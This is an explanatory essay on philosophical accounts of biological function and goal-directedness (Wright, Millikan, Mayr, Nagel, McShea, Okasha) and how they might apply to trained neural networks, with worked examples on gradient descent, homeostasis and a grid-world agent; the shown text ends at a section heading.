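# Biological function and purpose as models for goals in artificial systems

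## What functions and goals are, and how neural networks are trained

In biology, the function of a part or trait is what it is for, as opposed to everything else it happens to do. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. A goal is the end state towards which a behaviour, a process or a whole system is directed. The goal of a salmon swimming upriver is to reach the stream where it hatched. Teleology is the explanation of a thing by its purpose or end. William Harvey wrote about the chief function of the heart in 1616, and zoologists have more recently debated what stotting, the stiff-legged leaping of gazelles, is for. The Harvey and stotting examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), whose 2026 revision reports wide agreement that biology cannot do without such notions.

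Nobody designed hearts or salmon, but philosophers of biology have developed several rival accounts of how they can still have functions and goals. These accounts may also be relevant to artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models. People build these networks, but an automatic procedure determines most of how they work inside. Asking what an inner part of a trained network is for, or whether the network has a goal, is therefore much more like asking about a kidney than about a camera, whose parts people designed.

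### Explaining a thing by its effect

"The heart is for pumping blood" sounds like it explains why animals have hearts. But a heart has to exist before it can pump anything, so the sentence seems to explain the heart by one of its later effects. In *Function and Teleology* (2008), Garson asks how the kidney's capacity to filter blood can explain why it is there, unless the future influences the present. Philosophers call this the problem of backwards causation.

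Explaining a human action by its goal does not require the future to cause the present. When a woman exercises for the sake of her health, her present thought of her future health causes the exercise, together with her other beliefs and desires. Explaining the heart in the same way would require somebody to have had the thought, which raises a second worry, that teleology seems to put minds where there are none. Thomas Aquinas accepted the implication. He argued that things without intelligence reach their ends only because something intelligent directs them, as an archer aims an arrow, and he took this as a proof of God. Immanuel Kant, at least in one strand of his thought, allowed scientists to study organisms as if someone had designed them, but only as a guide to research and never as part of the findings. Neither view helps a biologist who thinks that hearts literally have a function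 and that nobody gave it to them.

A third worry is where the standard for a malfunction comes from. A malfunction is a part's failure to do what it is for, so there must be a standard that the part can fall short of. In the disease glomerulonephritis, the kidney's tiny filters swell and the organ filters badly. Filtering is still its function, which is why doctors call it diseased. If "function" meant whatever a part does, no part could ever malfunction. A camera's standard comes from its manufacturer, who made it to take pictures, but a kidney has no manufacturer. It filters blood and sometimes grows hard deposits of calcium, and a list of these facts doesn't show that filtering is what it is *supposed* to do.

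### Natural selection and the word "teleonomy"

Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection explains how organisms can appear designed without a designer. Organisms of the same kind vary, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and more young are born than can survive. When an inherited difference helps organisms live longer or breed more, they leave more descendants, and the difference becomes more common in the next generation. Biologists call an organism's or a type's expected success in leaving descendants its fitness. Over many generations, small advantages can build up into something as intricate as a heart. The process involves no foresight. *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (2023) points out that selection needs a surplus of variants, some of them expendable, and that a good fit with the environment emerges only after the fact. Many philosophers have since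 used this history to define functions, proposing that a trait's function is whatever its earlier instances did that led selection to favour them.

Even with this theory, biologists avoided mentioning purposes for a long time. Some wrote that a turtle came ashore *and* laid its eggs, rather than that it came ashore *to* lay them. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh thought this avoidance was confused, and in 1958 he proposed the word "teleonomic" to describe end-directed systems. Dresow and Love (2023) reconstruct his reasons in *Teleonomy*. Pittendrigh held that the study of adaptation suffered from its old association with Aristotle, whom he took to believe that purposes themselves bring about their effects, so that a fish has a swim bladder because it needs one. The new word would let biologists recognise that turtles and salmon are directed at ends without accepting purposes as causes. Teleonomy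 is the goal-directedness of living things, understood as a product of ordinary causes and not of foresight.

Pittendrigh was unfair to Aristotle, who, as Dresow and Love note, distinguished the end for which a thing exists from the cause that produces it. Hennig (2011) observes that Pittendrigh mentions his new word, "teleonomy", only in passing, and Garson that he never explains what "end-directed" means. Later writers tried to explain it, including the biologist Ernst Mayr, who appealed to evolved programs, and the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who appealed to self-correcting systems. Dresow and Love doubt that the word is still needed, because philosophers have shown that some teleological explanations respect the ordinary order of cause and effect. But it does help distinguish a *phenomenon* that needs explaining, such as a salmon reliably finding its way home, from a *form of explanation*,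 such as saying that hearts exist because they pump blood. An explanation of this form can be good even when nothing is pursuing a goal.

### How a function differs from a goal

Function and goal are easily confused, often without harm. Saying that attracting mates is the function of a bird's dance means practically the same as saying it is the dance's goal. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives an example where only "function" fits. A zoologist can sensibly investigate the function of a stag's antlers, but it would be meaningless to look for their goal. A goal requires a behaviour or process that can progress towards an end state. Antlers are a structure, though the stag may have a goal when he fights with them.

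Goals and functions also differ in who or what has them. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach warmer places, we can also say that this is the *swallow's* goal in flying south. The function of a part does not always belong to the whole animal in this way. The function of a dog's kidney is to filter blood, but it would be odd to call that the dog's function.

The harder cases are behaviours whose function and goal differ. The philosopher Larry Wright described one in 1973. Freshwater plankton change their depth during the day. Wright wrote that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experiments with artificial lamps can establish. He took the function of the behaviour to be a steady supply of oxygen, the level of which normally varies with sunlight.

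Wright had the biology partly wrong. Okasha agrees that light is the main cue but thinks oxygen is an unlikely benefit. The leading candidate for the function is avoiding predators that hunt by sight, which is correlated with avoiding light. Recent fieldwork fits this explanation better than Wright's. *High-resolution in situ imaging reveals size-specific moonlight responses in zooplankton* (Dickerson, Jechow and colleagues, 2026) describes lowering a camera through a German lake 70 times over four dates, two near a new moon and two near a full moon. On the new-moon dates, the cladocerans, small crustaceans that include water fleas, were at an average depth of 9.1 metres by day and 6.9 metres at night. The larger animals, which fish see most easily, avoided light more strongly than the small ones and sank as the full moon rose. Moonlight is bright enough to help fish hunt but much too faint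 to affect the oxygen supply, and the lake had no shortage of oxygen at any depth that could have mattered to the migration. The evidence is indirect because the team did not measure predation. Avoiding harmful ultraviolet light is also a likely benefit.

The goal of migrating plankton looks more like keeping light below a maximum than keeping it constant. According to *Animal behavior is central in shaping the realized diel light niche* (2022), they commonly stay below the depth at which light reaches a certain threshold, and they respond quickly when that depth changes, even because of a passing cloud. *A marine zooplankton community vertically structured by light* (2021) found that in the Arctic, one such threshold set a soft limit on how close to the surface the animals came across days, seasons and years, though they could be anywhere below it.

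None of this damages Wright's main point. Plankton in a tank with a lamp above and no fish still sink when the lamp brightens, and they reach their goal when they reach dimmer water, even though they have no predator to escape. Their goal depends on how the behaviour works now, not on the benefit that explains why it evolved, which their ancestors gained in lakes.

Okasha adds a complication. Suppose a behaviour leads to a goal state, which in turn leads to some benefit. If the benefit raises fitness, so does the goal state, and we could equally call reaching the goal state the function. Picking out "the" function in such a chain is partly a matter of convention. The plankton may be an example, since dim water presumably protects them by hiding them from fish. We could then correctly say that the function of sinking is to reach the dark or that it is to avoid being eaten.

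### How training shapes a neural network

An artificial neural network is a very large formula that turns some numbers into others, so text, images and sound must first be converted into numbers. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights, each of which sets how strongly one unit in the network affects another. Large language models have billions of weights. A network with random weights produces noise, and training is the search for weights that make its output useful.

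The search needs a measure of error, the loss, which is large when the output is far from the wanted one and small when it is close. Gradient descent then repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss. A network with a single weight *w* is enough to show how. Let it compute *w* × 2, and let the wanted answer be 6, with the squared difference as the loss:

- At *w* = 1 the output is 2 and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss at this point is −16, meaning that a small increase in *w* lowers the loss about 16 times as much.
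- The rule is to subtract a small fraction of the slope from the weight. With a fraction of 0.05, *w* becomes 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76.
- The next step gives *w* = 2.28 and a loss of about 2.07. Further steps bring *w* ever closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

In a real network, the gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each weight, and each step changes all the weights at once. Developers use refined versions of this rule. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes AdamW as the default for language models.

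Supervised learning is training on examples paired with the right answer, such as photographs labeled with the names of the animals in them. Language models begin with a variant called pretraining, in which the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. A token is a word or part of a word. People don't need to label the text because, as *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) explains, it already contains the correct next word.

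*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) works through an example with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. After "The quick brown fox", the network gives every token a probability, and training should raise the probability *p* of "jumps". The usual loss is −log *p*. Using natural logarithms, the loss would be about 10.4 if the network gave every token the same probability, and about 0.7 if it gave "jumps" a probability of 0.5. Pretraining adds up this loss over a large body of text, which for Meta's Llama 3 was more than 15 trillion tokens.

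Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained network. Supervised fine-tuning keeps pretraining's loss and next-token task and replaces only the data, with a much smaller and better collection, such as good answers to users' requests.

The other common form of training is reinforcement learning, in which the system receives a numerical reward for what it does over a series of steps. *Large Language Models* (2025), a paper about the use of these models in physics, describes the simplest version for text. The network responds to a query, the response is given a reward, and training changes the weights to raise the average reward. A second network, the reward model, often assigns the reward. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how developers train the reward model on outputs that people have ranked, then use its scores to adjust the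 first network.

Supervised training compares the network's output with an answer somebody has supplied. In reinforcement learning there may be no such answer. The network produces its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The training objective is the loss that training lowers or the reward that it raises. The name can cause a confusion much like the one about the plankton. The objective is part of the training procedure, and whether the trained network has that goal, or any goal, is a separate question.

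### Four questions for any account

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers who want a naturalistic account of function mostly require it to explain something, distinguish functions from lucky accidents, and allow for malfunction. Adding a question about history gives four tests for accounts of both functions and goals.

1. *Does the account explain why the thing is there?* This is the puzzle about the heart again. Some accounts decline to answer it, and use functions to explain how an organism manages to do what it does.

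2. *Does it allow malfunction?* A diseased kidney should come out as failing at something. The demand has its critics. Paul Davies and Arno Wouters both deny that malfunction matters much to the way biologists actually attribute functions, though doctors would find it hard to give up.

3. *Does it single out one function or goal?* Noses hold up spectacles, and the sound of a heartbeat can save a life by alerting a doctor, yet neither is what the organ is for. Excluding accidents is the easier half of the test. The harder half is choosing among the links of a single chain, like that from sinking to darkness to safety, where there may be no one right answer to find.

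4. *Does it depend on history?* Garson divides theories of function along this line. Etiological accounts make a thing's function depend on its causal past, and consequentialist accounts look to what it contributes to the system around it. Harvey is an awkward witness for accounts that rest on natural selection, since he identified the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin published. In the case of a neural network, an etiological account has to look at the training run to say what a part is for, whereas a consequentialist can start from the finished weights.

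## Goal-directed processes according to Mayr and Nagel

Ernst Mayr and Ernest Nagel agreed about most examples of goal-directed processes, such as a salmon returning to its stream, an egg developing into an adult, and a body keeping its temperature steady. They disagreed about what these examples have in common. Mayr thought it was an evolved program inside the organism, while Nagel thought it was the way a system responds to disturbances.

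### Mayr's evolved programs

Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, called a process teleonomic if it "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". He defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. The program contains a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using the blueprint. The goal may be a structure (as in the growth of an embryo), a bodily state, a place, or an act such as mating.

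Mayr also uses the idea of a program to answer the problem of backwards causation. A program is a material thing that exists before the process it controls. The program that guides a salmon to its home stream is already in the fish's body when it leaves the sea, so nothing in the future has to cause the journey upriver.

Programs differ in how much they depend on experience. A *closed* program has its complete instructions in the DNA, and Mayr thought most instinctive behaviour in insects depends on closed programs. An *open* program has gaps that experience fills. A gosling inherits the tendency to follow its parent, but learns what its parent looks like only after hatching. Mayr also recognised *somatic* programs, which are in the body rather than the genes. When a male turkey displays to a female, a program in his nervous system controls his movements. This program developed under the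 direction of his genes but now operates independently of them.

Many processes reach an endpoint without having a program or a goal. Rivers flow into the sea, hot iron cools, and dropped stones hit the ground. Mayr called such processes "teleomatic" because natural laws bring them about automatically.

The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels objected that we can predict the fall of a stone, so by Mayr's standards the stone must be programmed to fall. Mayr replied that if a stone falls in the mountains and kills somebody, Engels would have to say it was programmed to kill. That reply is hardly fair, since nobody could have predicted the death. His better reply was that natural laws apply in the same way to every lump of uranium or iron, whereas programs are highly specific and often unique.

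### Nagel's objections to programs

In his 1977 lectures, Nagel divided accounts of goal-directedness into three kinds: the intentional view, the program view and the system-property view. Supporters of the intentional view start from a person who has a goal in mind and acts to achieve it. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield extended this to any process that arises from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel's counterexample, as Okasha reports it, was a tadpole becoming a frog. The tadpole's genes may contain something that represents the frog, but it is not usefully like a desire or a belief.

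Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if a program controls it. Nagel had several objections to this view, one of which was the knee reflex, in which the leg kicks when a doctor taps below the kneecap. Nagel thought that a program controls the kick but that the kick has no goal. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012) gives Nagel's reason, that the reflex lacks persistence. If someone holds the leg down, the reflex does not produce a kick in another way.

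Mayr answered that some reflexes are clearly teleonomic, such as closing the eyelid when something approaches the eye. He dismissed the knee jerk as an irrelevant property of certain nerves, like the sound of the heart. But that only shows that the kick has no *function*, and his definition of teleonomic requires a program, not a function. Both men probably underrated the knee jerk, in which the tap briefly stretches the thigh muscle and the muscle contracts in response. The same reflex helps to stop a standing person's legs from buckling, and holding a posture against disturbances is a good example of what Nagel meant by goal-directedness.

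Another of Nagel's objections was that if being automatic disqualifies a process from being goal-directed, then it disqualifies the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to include. Mayr had originally allowed that "teleonomic" might cover human artifacts, even loaded dice, but by 1992 he considered artifacts "only analogs" of teleonomic systems. This avoids the objection, but he never explained why a clock's mechanism isn't prearranged information that controls a process. Nagel also found the distinction between open and closed programs hard to apply in practice.

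Nagel's main objection to Mayr's definition was that nobody can observe the program it refers to. We judge that a salmon is heading home by watching it, so Nagel thought a definition should refer to behaviour. Mayr accepted that biologists infer programs from what organisms do. But as Okasha points out, Nagel was confusing what makes something goal-directed with how we find out that it is. Doctors diagnosed tuberculosis from its symptoms long before anyone had seen the bacterium, even though the symptoms weren't what made it tuberculosis.

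Okasha's greater concern is the biology. Genes are important in all of Mayr's examples, but which genes are active often depends on conditions in and around the organism, so the genome is not a fixed store of instructions. Open programs do not solve this problem, because an open program is still supposed to start the process. Okasha concludes that the genetic program is at best a metaphor.

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, describe a case from biologist Michael Levin's work. If experimenters cut the head and tail off a flatworm and alter the electrical state of what remains, it can grow a head at each end. If they then cut off both heads, it grows two more, although its genes are unchanged. Mayr could have called the altered electrical pattern a somatic program, since he thought of each stage of development as a program for the next. But if any bodily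 state that shapes a later one counts as a program, calling the pattern a program explains very little.

### Nagel's system-property view

Nagel's own view came from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. He held that a system is goal-directed because of the way its parts are organised, and that it makes no difference whether the parts are alive. The view needs four terms:

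- The *state variables* are the quantities that describe the system at a given moment.
- The *goal state* is a value, or a range of values, of some of these variables.
- A *disturbance* is a change that would take the system away from the goal state, or stop it getting there, if nothing else changed.
- A *compensation* is a further change, caused by the disturbance, that brings the system back.

A system is directed towards a goal state if it can compensate for a range of disturbances. This range is always limited. For example, people die if they go without water for long enough.

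Nagel's standard example was the water content of human blood, which he put at about 90%. (This is about right for plasma, the liquid part.) In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau writes that the kidneys remove water from the blood, the muscles release water into it, and both adjust their rates when the concentration changes.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let *w* be the percentage of water, and let one unit of water change it by one percentage point. Suppose the kidneys remove 2 + 0.25(*w* − 90) units in each period and the muscles release 2 − 0.25(*w* − 90). At 90%, both rates are 2 and *w* stays constant. If drinking raises *w* to 91, the kidneys remove 2.25 units and the muscles release 1.75, so *w* falls to 90.5. It falls to 90.25 in the next period and continues to approach 90. If sweating lowers *w* to 89, the same rules raise it to 89.5 and then 89.75.

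The example has the two features that Nagel thought every goal-directed system must have. *Plasticity* is the ability to reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. The blood returns to 90% from above or below, and if the kidneys stopped adjusting and kept removing 2 units, the muscles could still bring the blood back to 90%, though more slowly. *Persistence* is the ability to return to a course towards an end after a disturbance, as the blood does after the drink.

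Nagel added a third requirement, *orthogonality*. Within certain limits, the value of each variable at a given moment must be compatible with any simultaneous values of the others. He meant this to exclude simple physical systems such as a marble in a bowl, where gravity and the slope determine the force on the marble at each position. His example of a system that meets the requirement was the Watt governor, a spinning device on a steam engine whose arms spread as the engine speeds up, reducing the steam supply. If an engineer disconnects the governor, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed, because the connection comes from how the machine is built and not directly from a law of nature.

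### A trained agent in a small grid

The same terms apply to a trained network. Suppose reinforcement learning has produced an agent that moves one square at a time across a six-by-six grid to a goal. Its state variables are its column and row, and the goal state is (5, 5). It starts at (2, 2) and normally goes three squares right and then three up. After two moves it is at (4, 2), with one move right and three up to go. An experimenter then moves it to (2, 4). If the agent goes three right and one up from there, it has compensated for the disturbance.

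A second agent might have learned only a list of moves: right three times, then up three times. It behaves exactly like the first until it is disturbed. If displaced to (2, 4), it continues its list with one move right and three up, ending against the top wall at (3, 6). Nagel would say it was never directed at the goal square, because it has no persistence. Mayr's view is less clear. The list is prearranged information that normally leads to the goal, and Mayr denied that feedback is essential to goal-directed behaviour, but he also expected programs to allow for disturbances.

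Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned persistence and plasticity into measurements. Persistence is

*P* = (share of moves that go towards the goal − *R*) / (1 − *R*),

where *R* is the share we would expect from random movement. In the nine squares with columns and rows from 2 to 4, two of the four possible moves bring our agent closer, so *R* is 0.5. Suppose the experimenter puts it on these squares 20 times, and its next move is towards the goal 18 times. Then *P* = (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8. Random movement would score about 0, and an agent that never made a mistake would score 1.

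They measure plasticity by plotting the typical length of an agent's path against its starting distance from the goal and dividing 1 by the slope. An agent that takes 4 moves from a distance of 2, 8 from a distance of 4 and 12 from a distance of 6 has a slope of 2 and a plasticity of 0.5. An agent that always takes a shortest path has a plasticity of 1.

Lee and McShea measured the persistence and plasticity of *E. coli* bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient, and of a person using one finger to find a hidden heat source under a metal plate. The bacteria's persistence was about 0.04 in most of the channel, compared with 0.08 to 0.47 for the person at moderate distances. But the bacteria's plasticity was 0.71 for one finish line and 0.50 for another, while the person's was 0.18. The tasks were too different to tell from these figures whether the bacteria or the person was more goal-directed,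 and the bacterial plasticity figures include only the bacteria that reached the line. Lee and McShea also conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that persistence and plasticity are partly independent.

Neither measure can identify a goal or establish that a system has one, because somebody has to decide what the goal is before counting the moves towards it.

### The marble in the bowl

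A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any side and returns there when pushed. It therefore has plasticity and persistence, as does almost anything that settles into an equilibrium. Nagel agreed that the concept of goal-directedness would be useless if it applied to all these systems. It is therefore useful only if orthogonality, or some requirement like it, can exclude them.

Bedau argues that none can. It is not clear which variables Nagel thought had to be independent, so Bedau tries several versions of the requirement, along with some possible repairs:

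| Added requirement | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes the band's length |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes |
| The restoring forces are coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood |
| The disturbing and restoring forces are independent | Most real goal-directed systems fail, because they work by matching one to the other |
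| These forces are independent except for the balance that the system itself produces | The marble passes, because the balance disappears when somebody shatters the bowl |
| The causal link between these forces is not simple and direct | A pendulum with enough pointless machinery attached passes |

The fifth requirement is Nagel's final version, and it deserves a better defence than Bedau gives it. Perhaps both variables must still exist after the separation. A disconnected governor meets this condition because its arms still have some spread and the engine still has a speed. When the bowl shatters, however, there is no restoring force left to vary independently. But a weight hanging on a spring also meets the condition, and nobody thinks that it has a goal. Once somebody unhooks the weight, the spring can have any length, whatever the position of the weight.

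Bedau thinks that these repairs fail because they leave out value. The behaviour of a goal-directed system has to be good for something, such as the animal that contains it or the people who use it. He imagines a creature whose sense of balance depends on a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. The object moves exactly as a marble in an ordinary bowl does, but it is part of a goal-directed system because it benefits the creature. The value requirement separates the two cases well, but to apply it we need to know what kinds of things can benefit. Bedau thinks that plants have interests of their own and that solar systems do not, and he admits that explaining why would take a theory of value.

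His proposal also implies, awkwardly, that an agent's behaviour in the grid has no goal if the square it is heading for is of no use to anyone, even if the agent recovers from every disturbance on the way.

### Missing goals and too many goals

A salmon may swim hundreds of kilometres towards a stream that has dried up. We would still say that it was trying to reach the stream, even though no compensation can bring it to the goal state and the stream cannot send it any signal. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this difficulty in 1959, and Lee and McShea illustrate it with the search for the Holy Grail. The philosopher Douglas Ehring later made a similar objection about impossible goals, which no combination of a system's variables could achieve.

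A defender of Nagel can reply that the salmon would have arrived if the stream had still been there. Mayr has the simpler answer that the goal was always in the salmon's program, which is intact.

Malfunction causes a related problem. Suppose diseased kidneys hold the blood at 93% water and return it to 93% after every disturbance. On Nagel's view, 93% is the goal, although a doctor would say the system is failing to maintain 90%. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by making normativity a key feature of goal-directed activity, which means there is a standard that behaviour can meet or miss. For a trained agent, though, Nagel's result can be useful. If the developers wanted the agent to reach (5, 5) but it reliably returns to (5, 2), it seems right to say that its goal is (5, 2) and that the training went wrong.

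The behaviour may also fit several goals at once. Suppose the square at (5, 5) was green throughout training. The agent's recoveries fit both the goal of reaching (5, 5) and that of reaching a green square. An experimenter can separate these by painting a different square green. If the agent goes to that square, it might be seeking green or the square that contrasts most with the others, and the experimenter would need another test to tell which. The same ambiguity arises with blood, since keeping its water at 90% also keeps cells from swelling or shrinking.

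Okasha concludes that a system's actual behaviour leaves its goal heavily underdetermined. Hypothetical behaviour may narrow the possibilities, but he prefers to look inside the system, as Mayr did. He adds that Nagel's features do not fit even people very well. When people fail, they sometimes try another way, but they also change their minds or give up. We call their behaviour goal-directed because they had a goal in mind.

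### Fields outside the system

The biologist Daniel McShea kept persistence and plasticity but looked for their source outside the system. In *Upper-directed systems*, McShea (2012) proposed that all apparently goal-directed things, including food-seeking animals, developing embryos, thermostats and torpedoes, move within a larger structure that directs them. He and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock call this structure a field, and their view field theory.

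Sea turtles find the beach where they hatched by following the Earth's magnetic field. The field is present wherever a turtle drifts, so the turtle can correct its course. Babcock and McShea therefore describe three levels: the field, the turtle within it, and the mechanisms inside the turtle that let it respond. They also discuss dung beetles, which roll their dung away from the pile in a straight line to avoid thieves. The beetles steer by the Milky Way, and they became disoriented when researchers fitted them with small shields that blocked their view of the sky. Researchers could not have discovered this reliance on the sky by studying only the beetles' nervous systems.

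Babcock and McShea use "field" more broadly than physicists do. They count the mosquitoes of the Arctic summer as a field. The mosquitoes can take 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single caribou, and the herds move to where there are fewer of them. The bowl is also a field for the marble. Babcock and McShea accept that the marble is goal-directed, but only minimally, because it is so simple. They limit what follows from this in *Agency as internal control* (2024), where they argue that goal-directedness does not imply agency, which requires an internal organisation that gives the system some control over what it does.

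Field theory is good at explaining how a system reaches its goal, but much less good at explaining why it has that goal. Nahas and Sachs, in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, summarise the theory as explaining a bacterium's behaviour by the chemical field around it rather than by the bacterium's organisation. But the same chemical gradient can attract one kind of bacterium and repel another. Similarly, we could train two agents to reach opposite corners of the same grid, and the difference between their goals would have to be in their weights. Babcock and McShea can reply that they never thought fields were sufficient, since the Milky Way directs very few of the things inside it. But they also hold that only the field directs and that the mechanism merely responds, and the two agents are a counterexample.

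### Whether we project goals onto nature

Mayr and Nagel both assumed that they already knew which processes were goal-directed and only had to find what these had in common. Okasha asks whether these processes have anything in common. Tadpoles become frogs, salamanders regrow limbs, and salmon find their streams, but understanding how one of these works does not help us understand the others. Psychologists have also found that people see purposes where there are none, starting in early childhood. Perhaps we group these processes together because they all seem to us to aim at an end or to have been designed to reach one, in which case we would be projecting goals onto nature.

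Okasha suggests that goal-directed processes may have nothing in common except their effect on us. This differs from the intentional view of Woodfield, who thought that such a process must really contain something like wanting.

McShea's fields are an attempt to find a structure that these varied cases share, but a structure that also includes marbles and bowls does not match the list that Mayr and Nagel started with. Lee and McShea's measurements do not settle the matter either, because the choice of goal might depend on someone's impressions even though the numbers do not. Okasha leaves both possibilities open. He thinks that goal-directedness could still be an objective property if the processes share an internal cause, and that the best candidate for this cause is an inner state that represents the goal.

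### Whether trained weights are a program

Mayr's definition of a program fits a network's weights well. They are material, since a computer stores them as physical states of its memory. They exist before the network runs, and they control what it does. Mayr also wrote that a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition, and that biologists and information theorists mean strictly the same thing by "program". The closest match among his examples is probably the turkey's somatic program. Genes direct the building of the turkey's nervous system, which then controls his display without them. Similarly, training code produces weights that then work without it. The weights also depend on the training data, much as an open program depends on experience.

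But in the same essay Mayr calls artifacts mere analogs and describes each program as the result of natural selection. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that a program's origin is irrelevant. His solution to the problem of backwards causation needs only a program that is material and exists before the process it guides, so excluding artifacts adds nothing to it. Trained weights meet both conditions.

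Okasha's doubts about the genome also apply less to neural networks. A network's weights stay the same in ordinary use, so they are more like a fixed store of instructions than DNA is. The network's output still depends on its input as well as its weights.

A program must also contain a blueprint of the goal, which is the more difficult condition. The weights of the agent that learned a list of moves may contain nothing about (5, 5). A language model stops writing when it produces an end-of-text token, but this is only an endpoint, like the end of a rainstorm. The fact that weights control a process does not show that they encode a goal for it.

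On Mayr's view, the end of training doesn't change whether a network is goal-directed. If the weights contain a program with a goal, that program is still there every time the network runs.

On Nagel's view we have to separate the training run from the trained network. Recall the network with a single weight *w*, for which training found the value 3. If somebody changes *w* to 2 during training, the next step of gradient descent raises it to 2.4, and later steps bring it back towards 3. If somebody changes it after training has stopped, it stays at 2. The weights no longer compensate for anything. (Whether low loss was ever a *goal* of the training run is a further question.)

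A network with fixed weights can still compensate through its actions. When the experimenter lifted the grid agent, its weights stayed the same but its next moves changed. Compensating this way requires the network's outputs to affect its later inputs, so a network that labels one photograph and stops cannot correct its course. A language model that runs some code, reads the error message and tries a different approach meets this requirement, so on Nagel's view it can have a goal long after its training has ended.

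According to field theory, something in the trained agent's surroundings must guide it, such as the squares it can detect. If nothing in the grid affects its moves, as with the agent that follows a list, no field directs it. If Okasha's suggestion is right, the end of training does not change whether the network has a goal. Anyone who watches the agent recover and reach its square will still get the impression that it wanted to get there.

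## Functions as effects that were selected

Nagel looked only at how a system behaves, so he could not explain why diseased kidneys count as failing. Larry Wright, the philosopher who discussed the plankton, published an account in 1973 that started instead from why animals have kidneys. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, observed that much of the next twenty years' work in effect refined Wright's idea, even when the people doing it denied this.

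### Wright's definition and the leaking hose

Wright's definition has two clauses. The function of X is Z if and only if

1. Z is a result of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

Circulating blood is a function of the heart because it is a result of having a heart and is also why animals have hearts. The thumping sound is a result too, but it isn't why animals have hearts, so thumping is not a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that Wright wanted one formula for both tools and organs, and one that creationists could use as well as evolutionary biologists. He therefore didn't specify what kind of process the word "because" had to refer to.

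Christopher Boorse showed in 1976 that Wright's definition counts too many things as functions. He imagined a scientist who builds a laser and supplies it with chlorine through a rubber hose. The hose breaks and the scientist notices, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The escaping gas is a result of the break, and it is also the reason the break is still there, since the scientist would otherwise have mended the hose. Both of Wright's conditions hold, so by his definition the break has the function of releasing gas.

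Wright later conceded a similar case, in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go. By the original definition, his grip has the function of letting electricity run through him. Wright therefore added that the result must be a "virtue", which for natural selection means that it must be adaptive. This rules out the pole and the hose, but the definition still has trouble with malfunction. A kidney that cannot filter blood does not produce filtering as a result, so filtering seems not to be its function.

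### Selection among earlier instances

In the 1980s Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander replaced Wright's clauses with a claim about ancestors. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) argues that the function of an organism's part is, roughly, whatever parts of that type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for that part. Boorse's break has no function by this definition, because it does not descend from earlier breaks that multiplied because they released gas.

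The definition also avoids backwards causation, as Garson shows with zebra stripes. According to the leading hypothesis, stripes deter biting flies, which avoid landing on striped surfaces. Striped zebras therefore left more offspring than unstriped ones, and their descendants inherited the stripes. So a zebra has stripes today because of an effect that its ancestors' stripes had in the past.

Millikan's theory is more general, and covers words, customs and tools as well as organs. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, describes two ways in which a thing can have F as what she calls its proper function:

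- The thing is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier things that did F partly because of the properties copied, and it exists because they did F.
- A device with the function F produced the thing, and that device normally does F by producing things like it. Millikan calls this a *derived* proper function.

A trait that no ancestor had can still have a derived function. In the earlier example, a gosling learns what its parent looks like. Its memory of that particular goose is new, but the learning mechanism is old, and natural selection favoured it because it made goslings follow their parents. The memory therefore has the derived function of helping the gosling follow its parent. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that every selected-effect theory needs derived functions, though Garson and Nicholas Shea would also count some learning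 as a form of selection in its own right.

On this account, a trait can malfunction because it can have a function that it performs badly or not at all. Garson explains that a trait's function depends on its history, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present condition. A kidney with glomerulonephritis still has the function of filtering because filtering by earlier kidneys explains why it exists, but it filters badly because it is swollen.

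Millikan's main reason for looking at history was that words such as "heart", "can opener" and "mating display" apply both to things that work and to things that don't. She asked what puts the useless ones in the same category. Resemblance to the working ones is neither necessary nor sufficient. A can opener designed on a new principle may look like no other can opener and never open a can, while a piece of driftwood can look exactly like an oar without being one. The explanation also can't be that typical members of the category work, since the typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate.

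Paul Davies has argued that selected-effect theories make malfunction impossible. If hearts form a type because they can all do what selection favoured hearts for doing, then an organ that cannot pump isn't a heart, so it isn't a malfunctioning heart. Sullivan-Bissett (2016) answers him at length in *Malfunction defended*. A proposal by Neander and Alexander Rosenberg provides one good reply. They sort parts by descent instead of ability, tracing a line of inheritance from ancestral parts to present ones and dividing it wherever selection for some effect starts or stops. A heart that cannot pump still counts as a heart because it belongs to the same stretch of the line as the hearts of its owner's parents, which could pump.

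### Functions that change

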